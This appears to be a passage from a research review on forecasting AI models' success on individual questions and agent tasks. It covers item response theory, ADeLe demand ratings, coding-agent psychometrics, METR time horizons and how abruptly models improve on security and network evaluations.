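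Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The embeddings may not capture what makes a question hard across different kinds of task, or language models may be inherently unpredictable because their output is partly random. The first seems more likely, because the target models ran at a setting that removes nearly all randomness and were more predictable on the kinds of questions the assessors were trained on. Two questions about different subjects have very different embeddings even if they are equally hard, so an assessor trained without arithmetic questions has little basis for predicting success on them.

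Predictors that see the model's answer work better on new datasets than those that see only the question. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to judge whether other models' answers were correct, which is checking rather than success prediction. After training on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, the judge reached an AUROC of 0.90 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, matching a judge trained on TriviaQA itself. Its probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.105 compared with 0.023 for the judge trained on TriviaQA, but adjusting them with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031. A judge can use its general knowledge to check answers, and this still helps on a new dataset, whereas an assessor that sees only the question has to rely on patterns in which questions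 the target model fails.

### PredictaBoard and the cost of high standards

PredictaBoard, a benchmark released in 2025, tested assessors on a larger scale. It scores a target model and an assessor as a pair, because a user needs both a model that is often right and a warning when it is likely to be wrong. Its first experiments covered 41 language models, each paired with 12 assessors, for a total of 492 pairs. Each assessor combined one of four ways of turning a question into numbers with one of three classifiers. The assessors learned from results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and were tested on new MMLU-Pro questions and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks on which earlier language models did badly.

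Most of the assessors did little better than forecasting at random or giving every question the same forecast. The best reached an AUROC near 0.7, far below the 0.92 for GPT-3 on data wrangling. This gap does not necessarily mean that newer models are less predictable, because MMLU-Pro questions look much alike and so offer fewer easy clues than prompts with different numbers of worked examples.

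An *accuracy-rejection curve* shows how much an assessor with an AUROC of 0.7 helps a user. The user rejects the questions with the lowest forecasts first, and the curve plots the target model's accuracy on the remaining questions against the share rejected. In the invented example below, a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. The assessor sorts the questions into five groups of 20 and gives every question in a group the same forecast.

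| Groups kept | Questions kept | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Best four | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| Best three | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Best two | 40 | 34 | 85% |
| Best one | 20 | 18 | 90% |

This assessor's AUROC is 0.69. If its forecasts were random, accuracy on the remaining questions would stay at about 70% however many the user rejected. With a perfect assessor, it would reach 100% once the user had rejected the 30 failures.

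The *predictably valid region* is the largest share of questions that the user can keep while accuracy on them meets a required level. In the example, it is 60% of the questions if the user requires 80% accuracy, 20% at 90%, and none at 95%.

The region shrinks so fast because the required ratio of right to wrong answers rises much faster than the required accuracy. An accuracy of 80% means four right answers for each wrong one, 90% means nine, and 95% means nineteen. The model in the example starts with 2.3. The user therefore has to keep successes at 1.7 times the rate of failures to reach 80%, 3.9 times to reach 90%, and 8.1 times to reach 95%. The best group contains 26% of the successes and 7% of the failures, which is just enough for 90%. PredictaBoard's best assessors discriminated about as well as the one in the example, and their predictably valid regions also shrank sharply at 90%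 and 95%.

The region depends on the target model's accuracy as well as on the assessor. Suppose a stronger model answers 90 of the 100 questions correctly, and the assessor separates its successes from its failures just as well as before, with the same AUROC of 0.69. The region at 90% now covers every question, so the user doesn't need an assessor at that level. The region at 95% grows from nothing to about 46% of the questions.

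### Choosing what an assessor learns to predict

An assessor can learn to predict a model's grade directly or to predict another measure that can be converted into the grade. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, tested whether predicting the grade directly works best. They used 20 prediction problems on tabular data, each with up to 255 versions of simple tree-based models to assess. In one of their examples, the owner of a model that estimates household energy use wants to know in advance how large its squared error will be.

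Training an assessor directly on a model's squared errors lets a few large errors dominate. Errors of 1, 2 and 10 units become 1, 4 and 100 when squared, and an assessor that minimises its own squared error is then fitted almost entirely to the last one. Training on a logistic error instead limits the influence of large errors, because it levels off as they grow. Under the paper's formula, the same three errors become about 0.13, 0.25 and 0.85. The assessor predicts the logistic error, and a fixed formula converts that prediction back to a squared error.

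The indirect route usually ranked the instances better. With an XGBoost assessor, its wins minus its losses came to 8 across ten datasets, although the gains were smaller than one would expect from this count. Training on more information did not help in general. Assessors that learned both the size and direction of each error did worse at predicting the size alone.

None of these target models was a language model, and the finding has no direct use on tests that mark answers only right or wrong, because converting a two-valued result still leaves two values. It could matter for essays, summaries or code that a grader scores on a scale. Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* that assessors have mostly predicted right-or-wrong results. Their method predicts graded scores for work such as summaries, translations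 and code, but only after seeing the output. Most of the evidence on assessors therefore comes from tasks with one short correct answer, where theory leaves the least room for the level claim to be true.

### Whether stronger models are easier to assess

Zhou and colleagues used the same assessor for target models of very different sizes, which comes close to testing the trend claim for predictions of success. The smallest GPT-3 model had an average accuracy of 52%, and the largest had 69%. The assessor's Brier score improved from 0.144 for the smallest model to 0.125 for the largest, but for both models it was a little over 40% lower than a base-rate forecaster's. Its AUROC rose only from 0.90 to 0.92.

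The Google models cover a wider range. Among those of the standard "dense" design, discrimination improved while the models were very weak and then levelled off. The AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.84 for models with 53 million to 422 million parameters, and between 0.83 and 0.88, with no clear trend, for those with one billion or more. Average accuracy in the larger group rose from 41% to 57%. The largest model was slightly harder to assess than the next largest.

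More recently, Xiao and colleagues ran an experiment in which they removed the answers, so their trained language models had to predict success from the question alone, as an assessor does. The targets were Qwen2.5-72B, which scores 83.5% on MMLU, and Llama3-70B, which scores 78.3%. Each model also served as an assessor for both. Neither the stronger nor the weaker target was consistently easier to predict. With Qwen as the assessor, the AUROC was 0.76 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. With Llama as the assessor, it was 0.73 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama.

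When Xiao and colleagues turned the assessors' probabilities into yes/no forecasts, about 83% were right for Qwen and 78% for Llama. Always predicting success would have done equally well for both models. The assessors had some ability to rank questions by how likely the model was to succeed, but too little to beat this baseline by identifying questions the model would probably fail.

For targets with seven or eight billion parameters, question-only assessors of similar size had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.76, about the same as for the large models. But the larger targets had larger assessors, and an assessor of fixed size might have predicted their results less accurately.

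Something like this happened when the predictor was fixed and could see the answers. Xiao and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B to judge each of four Qwen2.5 models on MMLU:

| Target model | Parameters (billions) | Correct judgements | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | 79.0% | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 79.2% | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 | 82.5% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 83.9% | 0.78 |

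The judges were right more often about the larger models but worse at telling their successes from their failures. The AUROC also fell on TriviaQA, from 0.91 to 0.86. A likely reason is that a judge best recognises mistakes on questions it could have answered itself, and stronger models make fewer such mistakes.

A single judge trained on the results of eight models declined less, from 0.89 to 0.84 across the same four targets on MMLU. It also had an AUROC of 0.88 for each of two models whose results were not in its training data, the small Phi-3-mini and the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

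It would count against the trend claim if question-only assessors showed the same decline. The GPT-3 and Google results show no sign of a decline, but those models still failed often, and many of their failures were easy to predict.

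## Predicting success from the difficulty of the question

Assessors that rely on a question's wording generalize poorly to new subjects. A measure of difficulty that covers every subject might do better. Psychologists have measured the difficulty of test questions for decades, and AI researchers have adapted their methods to language models.

### Item response theory

*Item response theory* (IRT) puts test-takers and questions on one scale. Each test-taker has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

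P(success) = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A language model with an ability of 2 has a σ(2 − 1) = 73% chance of success on a question of difficulty 1, a 50% chance at difficulty 2, and a 12% chance at difficulty 4. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7.

Other versions add more numbers for each question. One sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability, and doubling it raises the 73% to 88%. Another sets a minimum chance of success to account for guessing, since even a test-taker with no ability gets about a quarter of four-option questions right.

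Under the Rasch formula, greater ability moves the curve of success probability against difficulty towards harder questions without changing its shape. A strong model's success on questions near its own level is therefore exactly as predictable as a weak model's success on questions near the weak model's level. For success to become harder to predict as models get stronger, the curve would have to flatten, so that stronger models failed more questions well below their level and solved more questions well above it.

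A researcher fits the formula to a table of marks, with a row for each model and a column for each question, by finding the abilities and difficulties that make those marks most probable. The researcher can then estimate a new model's ability from its answers to a few questions of known difficulty. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected the answers of 65 language models to 109,564 questions. They fitted a version of IRT with several abilities per model to 55 of the models and tested it on the other ten. After seeing a new model's answers to 16 well-chosen questions, they could predict its average scores on 112 tasks it had not attempted, with a mean error below seven percentage points.

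Adding a new question is much harder because the table has no column for it, so every possible difficulty fits the marks equally well. The 112 tasks in Krumdick and colleagues' test were new only to the model under test. The 55 other models had already answered them, and the difficulties came from those answers.

The linear logistic test model, an extension of item response theory (IRT) from the 1970s, estimates difficulty from the question itself. It treats difficulty as a weighted sum of the question's features, such as the operations it requires. Once the weights have been learned from old questions, the formula can estimate the difficulty of a question nobody has answered. But it still gives each test-taker a single ability, so it cannot represent an AI model that is good at logic and poor at chemistry.

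### Rating what a question demands

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", rates each question on 18 scales of demand. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and *Nature* published a revised version in 2026. Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, scanning a text for details and understanding what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised a common one, and how much work it involves. For example, ten easy additions marked as a single question are harder to get right than one addition but need no more mathematical skill.

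Each scale has a written rubric that describes the levels from 0 to "5 or above", with three example questions for each level. The language model GPT-4o reads each question and assigns it a level on each scale. For example, the classic child psychology puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. The supplement to the *Nature* version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* also ties the levels to human performance. At level 2, a group of 100 people should almost certainly include someone who answers correctly, and at level 4 it would take a group of 10,000.

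GPT-4o also rates how hard the answer is to guess, from 0 for a question that gives its answer away to 100 for a good open-ended one. Each question then has 19 ratings. Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions this way, drawn from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks.

The rater does not need to see any model's answers, so a forecast based on the ratings is a success prediction. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), which applies the same scales to tests taken by people, gives the rater only the question and the scoring rules.

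### From ratings to a forecast

To measure a target model's abilities, Zhou and colleagues run it on the whole set of questions. For each scale, they plot its success rate at each level, leaving out questions that demand more on some other scale, and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning should therefore solve about half of the questions at level 4.

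These abilities already allow a rough forecast. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, given a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The differences are 1, −2, 3 and 2, which σ turns into 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. The model is strong enough on three scales but falls well short on the second, so it will probably fail. The ordinary average of the four percentages is 67%, which obscures the shortfall on the second scale. The geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) is 52%, because one small factor lowers the product sharply.

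A mean partway between these two worked best in the supplement's tests. With no further training, it reached an average AUROC of 0.76 across the target models, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.11. The main ADeLe assessor instead uses a random forest, trained on a target model's past results to predict success from the 19 ratings. The forest can learn that a single large shortfall usually leads to failure, or that a shortfall matters less when the answer is easy to guess.

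### Results by target model

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate forest for each of 15 target models and gave each forest three tests. The easiest used new questions from tasks in the training data, a harder one used tasks withheld from training, and the hardest used entire benchmarks withheld from training. The table gives the AUROC in each test. The *reasoning models* in the lower half write out a long chain of thought before answering. The four named R1-Distill are small models trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

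| Target model | Accuracy | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard models** | | | | |
| Babbage-002 | 10% | 0.786 | 0.751 | 0.694 |
| Davinci-002 | 16% | 0.774 | 0.741 | 0.718 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 22% | 0.785 | 0.733 | 0.716 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 38% | 0.813 | 0.791 | 0.778 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 41% | 0.811 | 0.795 | 0.776 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 46% | 0.820 | 0.799 | 0.786 |
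| LLaMA-3.2-90B | 65% | 0.860 | 0.834 | 0.804 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 68% | 0.870 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.882 | 0.852 | 0.826 |
| **Reasoning models** | | | | |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 35% | 0.781 | 0.757 | 0.705 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56% | 0.813 | 0.790 | 0.676 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 70% | 0.828 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75% | 0.841 | 0.812 | 0.703 |
| o1-mini | 77% | 0.860 | 0.837 | 0.728 |
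| o1 | 84% | 0.853 | 0.811 | 0.710 |

These figures are from the preprint. The averages in the *Nature* supplement are within 0.001 of the preprint's in all three tests, and its figure for GPT-4o on familiar tasks is 0.881. Both versions cover the same 15 models, the strongest of which is o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

Among the standard models, success became easier to predict as accuracy rose, even on new benchmarks. The trend claim implies this result for success, and base rates alone do not explain it. This may be partly because the weakest models fail in ways unrelated to difficulty. Zhou and colleagues report that Babbage-002 and Davinci-002 often repeated the prompt instead of trying to answer it.

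The reasoning models do not fit this pattern. On familiar tasks their success was almost as predictable as that of the best standard models, but on new benchmarks the AUROC for predicting it was below 0.73 for all six. That is close to the best results on PredictaBoard, whose assessors had no difficulty ratings.

Calibration was good throughout. The average ECE on new benchmarks was 0.037, with 0.015 for o1 and 0.058 for GPT-4o. The forecasts for o1 were about right on average but poor at identifying the questions it would fail.

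### How much the scales add

Zhou and colleagues compared their forest with two assessors that work from the question's text. One was another random forest, which used older embeddings that represent a text by averaging its word vectors. The other was LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model that they fine-tuned to predict success. The supplement adds simpler baselines. One used only GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. Another used only three of the 19 ratings, for how unusual the question is, how much work it involves and how hard the answer is to guess. The averages in this table give more weight to more accurate target models.

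| What the assessor used | Familiar tasks, average | New tasks, average | New benchmarks, average | New benchmarks, GPT-4o | New benchmarks, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 | 0.826 | 0.710 |
| Text, fine-tuned model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 | 0.740 | 0.704 |
| Text, embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 | 0.398 | 0.404 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 | 0.733 | 0.672 |
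| Three of the ratings | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 | 0.741 | 0.598 |

(The captions of the supplement's two tables on difficulty ratings for new material appear to swap "task" and "benchmark". The assignment here follows the ADeLe averages quoted in those captions.)

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model did as well as the 19 ratings. Training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each target model, while training the forest took four seconds on a laptop once the ratings existed. The assessor that used embeddings did nearly as well on familiar tasks, but its AUROC fell to 0.48 on new benchmarks. It had probably learned to recognise which benchmark a question came from and how well the target model did on that benchmark. A good score on familiar tasks can therefore come largely from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones, and the same assessor would be less useful to someone whose questions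 are all of one kind.

Scoring forecasts for several withheld benchmarks together can produce an AUROC as low as 0.40. Withholding a hard benchmark leaves easier ones in the training data, so an assessor with no other information will overestimate success on the hard benchmark. Likewise, it will underestimate success on an easy one. This may explain part of the embeddings' result.

On new benchmarks, the 19 ratings had the clearest advantage over the fine-tuned model for GPT-4o, where their AUROC was 0.09 higher. For o1, it was less than 0.01 higher. For the two larger R1-Distill models, a single difficulty rating did slightly better than all 19, with AUROCs of 0.703 and 0.710. The case for detailed difficulty scales is therefore much stronger for standard models than for reasoning models.

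For GPT-4o on familiar tasks, the form of the question also predicts success fairly well by itself. The three-rating baseline reached 0.81 without any information about the knowledge or reasoning required. But the other 16 ratings alone reached 0.87, so the forest was not relying only on form.

### A rater that cannot solve the questions

Rating a question's demands is easier than answering it. A person may see that a problem needs advanced number theory and a long calculation without being able to do either. GPT-4o solved 71% of the ADeLe questions and o1 solved 84%, so o1 must have succeeded where GPT-4o failed on at least 13% of the questions. GPT-4o's ratings of the questions' demands still predicted o1's success on familiar tasks with an AUROC of 0.85.

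The *Nature* supplement includes a harder test of this, in which LLaMA-3.1-8B did the rating. Its ratings agreed less well with a human panel's than GPT-4o's did (0.74 versus 0.86 on an index of agreement). But forests trained on its ratings still predicted o1's success with an AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.68 on new benchmarks.

This supports the level claim, because so weak a rater could not have predicted o1's answers nearly as well. Suppose LLaMA-3.1-8B can solve 46% of the questions, as the 11-billion-parameter LLaMA model did. If every question had a single right answer, the inequality m ≤ 1 + a − p would limit it to naming o1's answer 62% of the time, unless studying o1's answers made it more accurate. Someone who always forecast success for o1 would be right 84% of the time, and the ratings also help to identify likely failures. (The 62% is a calculated limit. Zhou and colleagues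 measured only predictions of success.)

The supplement gives two reasons to doubt that GPT-4o is the most predictable target only because it also rated the questions, and so might find hard whatever it is bad at. GPT-4o was still the most predictable target on familiar tasks when LLaMA-3.1-8B or DeepSeek-V3 rated the questions instead. The differences between GPT-4o's ratings and the human panel's also had almost no overall correlation with GPT-4o's failures.

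### Why reasoning models are harder to predict

o1's AUROC is 0.03 below GPT-4o's on familiar tasks and 0.12 below on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower predictability of the strongest models mainly to a shortage of very hard questions. The best models succeed fairly often even at level 5, so the set contains few questions that are clearly beyond them. It also contains few questions that are easy enough for the weakest models.

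The invented example below, based on the Rasch formula, shows how this can happen. In each row, the forecaster knows the model's ability and every question's difficulty exactly, and the test has equal numbers of questions at each difficulty level.

| Model's ability | Difficulty levels in the test | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 to 5 | 50% | 0.82 |
| 6 | 1 to 5 | 91% | 0.80 |
| 6 | 1 to 11 | 50% | 0.95 |

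The stronger model has a slightly lower AUROC on the same test, although its curve has the same shape as the weaker model's. Adding questions at levels 6 to 11 raises its AUROC to 0.95 without making success on any single question easier to predict. The mix of questions can therefore easily explain a difference as small as the one between o1 and GPT-4o on familiar tasks.

This explanation does not account for the larger difference on new benchmarks. All 15 models answered the same questions, so comparing models with similar accuracy is a fair test of it. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and LLaMA-3.1-405B solved 70% and 68% of the questions, but their AUROCs on new benchmarks were 0.69 and 0.82. The smallest reasoning model failed 65% of the questions, so many were hard for it, but its AUROC was still 0.07 lower than that of LLaMA-3.2-3B, which was about as accurate.

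The other explanation, which these comparisons favour, is that reasoning models are inherently harder to predict. Randomness may be one cause, since the supplement notes that developers usually run these models with a setting that adds randomness, which no assessor can predict. But randomness should lower the AUROC on familiar and new material alike, whereas the gap between R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and LLaMA-3.1-405B grows from 0.04 on familiar tasks to 0.13 on new benchmarks.

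Most of the gap therefore seems to arise because what an assessor learns about a reasoning model's failures on some benchmarks does not hold on others. The supplement gives some support for this. Logical reasoning was among the five most informative ratings for the OpenAI and LLaMA families but was not in the top ten for the R1-Distill models, perhaps because their training had made them better at logic. When Zhou and colleagues gave the forest only the six most informative ratings, its AUROC for o1 on new benchmarks rose from 0.71 to 0.74, while for GPT-4o it fell slightly. The full forest had apparently learned some patterns in o1's failures that were peculiar to the training benchmarks. (The comparison flatters the six ratings a little, since Zhou and colleagues chose them using results from all the benchmarks.)

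The size of the gap depends on the assessor. With six ratings, o1's AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.08 below GPT-4o's, and with logistic regression in place of the random forest, it was 0.21 below. GPT-4o also had the higher AUROC when other models did the rating, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size.

The four R1-Distill models all derive from Qwen models, and the study included no standard Qwen model, so their lower predictability could come from some other trait of Qwen models rather than from the chain of thought. This is less likely because o1 and o1-mini, which are not Qwen models, show the same drop on new benchmarks. A better comparison would run one model with and without a chain of thought on the same questions.

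The drop in AUROC from standard to reasoning models does not show that success is harder to predict for stronger models, since within either group it did not get harder to predict as models got stronger. Among the six reasoning models, accuracy rises from 35% to 84%, while AUROC mostly rises on familiar tasks and stays between 0.68 and 0.73 on new benchmarks, with no clear trend. These results are compatible with the trend claim but support it only weakly, because AUROC on new benchmarks rises only among standard models and the study has no results on output prediction to compare.

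Harder questions would help show how much of the drop comes from the test. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics that would divide questions now rated "5 or above" into levels from 5 to 10 and beyond. But adding many questions far beyond a model's ability raises its AUROC automatically, as the last row of the Rasch example shows. A fair comparison of target models would need a similar spread of questions around each model's own level, and several attempts at each question to separate chance from difficulty.

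## Predicting success on long tasks done by agents

A benchmark question usually calls for one answer. An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop: it takes an action, such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result and chooses its next action. A software task may take hundreds of actions, and many different sequences would solve it, but the result gets a single mark, often from automated tests. In theory, the level claim therefore has more room to hold on these tasks than on short questions. But success may also be harder to predict, since one early mistake can ruin the later work.

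### Forecasts for single coding tasks

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted the Rasch formula to coding agents. An agent's success depends on its language model and also on its *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Ge and colleagues estimate an ability for each and add them:

P(success) = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty).

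This split lets them combine results from several leaderboards. Few agents appear on more than one, but many models and scaffolds do.

A weighted sum of a new task's features gives an estimate of its difficulty, much as in the linear logistic test model. The features come from the issue text (a description of the bug or request), the code repository, a reference solution and the tests. A language model turns these sources into 15 ratings, such as how much specialist knowledge the task needs. Embeddings can be used instead of the ratings, and using both helped only slightly.

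SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro test whether agents can resolve issues in existing software. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has command-line tasks, and GSO tests whether agents can make programs run almost as fast as an expert's version. The table gives AUROCs. Its "full forecast" uses the ratings from all four sources for new tasks and benchmarks, and the two abilities for new agents.

| What was new | Benchmark | Baseline | Issue text only | Full forecast | Oracle |
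|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.786 | 0.845 | 0.945 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.918 |
| Tasks | GSO | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.774 | 0.916 |
| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.799 | 0.932 |
| Benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| Benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | | 0.743 | 0.912 |
| Agents | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | | 0.930 | 0.949 |
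| Agents | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | | 0.923 | 0.935 |

For new tasks, the baseline is the agent's average success rate. Its AUROC would be 0.5 for any single agent. It is higher here because Ge and colleagues scored all the agents together, so a forecaster can raise its AUROC by giving strong agents higher chances of success than weak ones. These figures are therefore not comparable with ADeLe's, which cover one target model at a time.

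The oracle is the same type of formula fitted to all the results, including the ones it predicts. It shows how well a forecaster could do with the best possible difficulty estimate for each task. On new tasks, the full forecast closes 28% to 56% of the gap between the baseline and the oracle.

Forecasts for new agents come much closer to the oracle. Other agents have already attempted the same tasks, and their average success on a task predicts the outcome by itself with an AUROC of about 0.85. But the method cannot forecast the success of agents that use a newly released language model, because the model and the scaffold must each have appeared in the training data.

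Some of the inputs exist only after someone has solved the task. A programmer with an open bug report has the issue text and the repository but no reference solution, and often no tests for the finished fix. Forecasts made from the issue text alone scored about 0.06 above the baseline on three benchmarks and slightly below it on GSO.

GSO was also the only benchmark where removing the reference solution lowered the AUROC much, from 0.774 to 0.728, probably because the expert's solution shows how much work it took to reach the required speed. On the other three benchmarks the AUROC fell by 0.012 or less, although the tests may have supplied some of the same information. Seeing one complete, acceptable output adds surprisingly little to a forecast of whether an agent will succeed.

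### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty without using any AI results. Its method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and the geometric mean of the successful attempts gives the human time t. For each agent, METR then fits the formula

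P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here h is the agent's *50% time horizon*, meaning that the agent has a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a human time h, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the odds of success are h/t. An agent with a two-hour horizon would then have an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task, 67% on a one-hour task and 33% on a four-hour task.

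The horizon does not measure how long an agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Horizons have grown quickly, from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the update found models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

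The exact horizons are uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged the task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than any single horizon.

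Predicting success from how long a task takes people assumes that the task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BRIDGE* by estimating task difficulties from AI results. They found that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so AI results can be used to estimate how long a task would take a person.

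Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems' results on METR's 228 tasks. They found that task difficulty rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of task length, but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Allowing for the flat stretch improved their forecasts on new families of tasks, mostly for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

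The time a task takes a human predicts AI success less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time correlates only weakly with AI success in understanding videos. They also cite *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which reports a similar result for a broad range of office work.

### What the length of a task leaves open

Even software tasks of similar length can have opposite results. METR looked at GPT-5's runs on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to the model's time horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks and always failed on another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the remaining third.

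A forecaster who knew only the human times would give each of these tasks about a 50% chance of success, for a Brier score of 0.25. One who also knew which third each task belonged to could score about 0.08, if the chance of success on the variable tasks is about half. Most of the uncertainty that remains after accounting for human time therefore comes from differences between tasks, and could in principle be removed. The removable share is somewhat smaller than these scores suggest, because METR makes only about six runs per task, and an agent with a 90% chance of success will succeed in all six about half the time.

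Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that agents succeed less often on longer tasks because they have a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. An agent's success rate would then halve whenever the task gets longer by a fixed amount. If only length mattered, an agent's runs on a task at its horizon would be like tosses of a fair coin, and six runs would all agree only 3% of the time. GPT-5's runs agreed on about two-thirds of the tasks, so other differences between tasks must also matter a great deal.

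Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 systems. If the time a task takes humans were the only feature of the task that affected success, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been unanimous (all successes or all failures), but 83% were. Giving each task its own difficulty did not fully explain this, so they also had to allow for tasks that suit one system better than another of similar ability.

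### From never solved to always solved

If an agent's results on single tasks are this consistent, a task that no earlier model ever solved can become one that a new model always solves. METR's smooth curves don't show such changes because they average over many tasks that become solvable at different points.

Performance on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has changed both gradually and abruptly. One test is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

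The change was more abrupt on the institute's hardest network. AISI reported in December 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded on it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, though a setup error had given the two Astra models extra starting access. A forecaster relying on GPT-5.6 Sol's record would have confidently but wrongly predicted failure for each of those completed runs.

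Steady improvement can produce a jump like this when a task has many steps that must all succeed. Suppose a task has 32 steps, each with the same chance of success, and the agent cannot recover from a failure. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the agent finishes in 3% of its attempts. At 98% per step it finishes in 52%, and at 99.5% in 85%. Forecasters who also count completed steps can see the improvement earlier than those who track only whether the agent finishes, as with Opus 4.6 on the 32-step network.

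Averages over many tasks change less abruptly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two generations of OpenAI models on security challenges graded by difficulty:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The gains were large, but many failures remained at every difficulty level. The difficulty labels were also a poor guide to success. Except at the elite level, they were almost useless for predicting whether GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

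Mertens and colleagues ran a much larger study, in which experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations across more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. They found little evidence of sudden jumps. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. An average can rise this smoothly even if many individual tasks change abruptly from failure to success, as long as they don't all do so at once.

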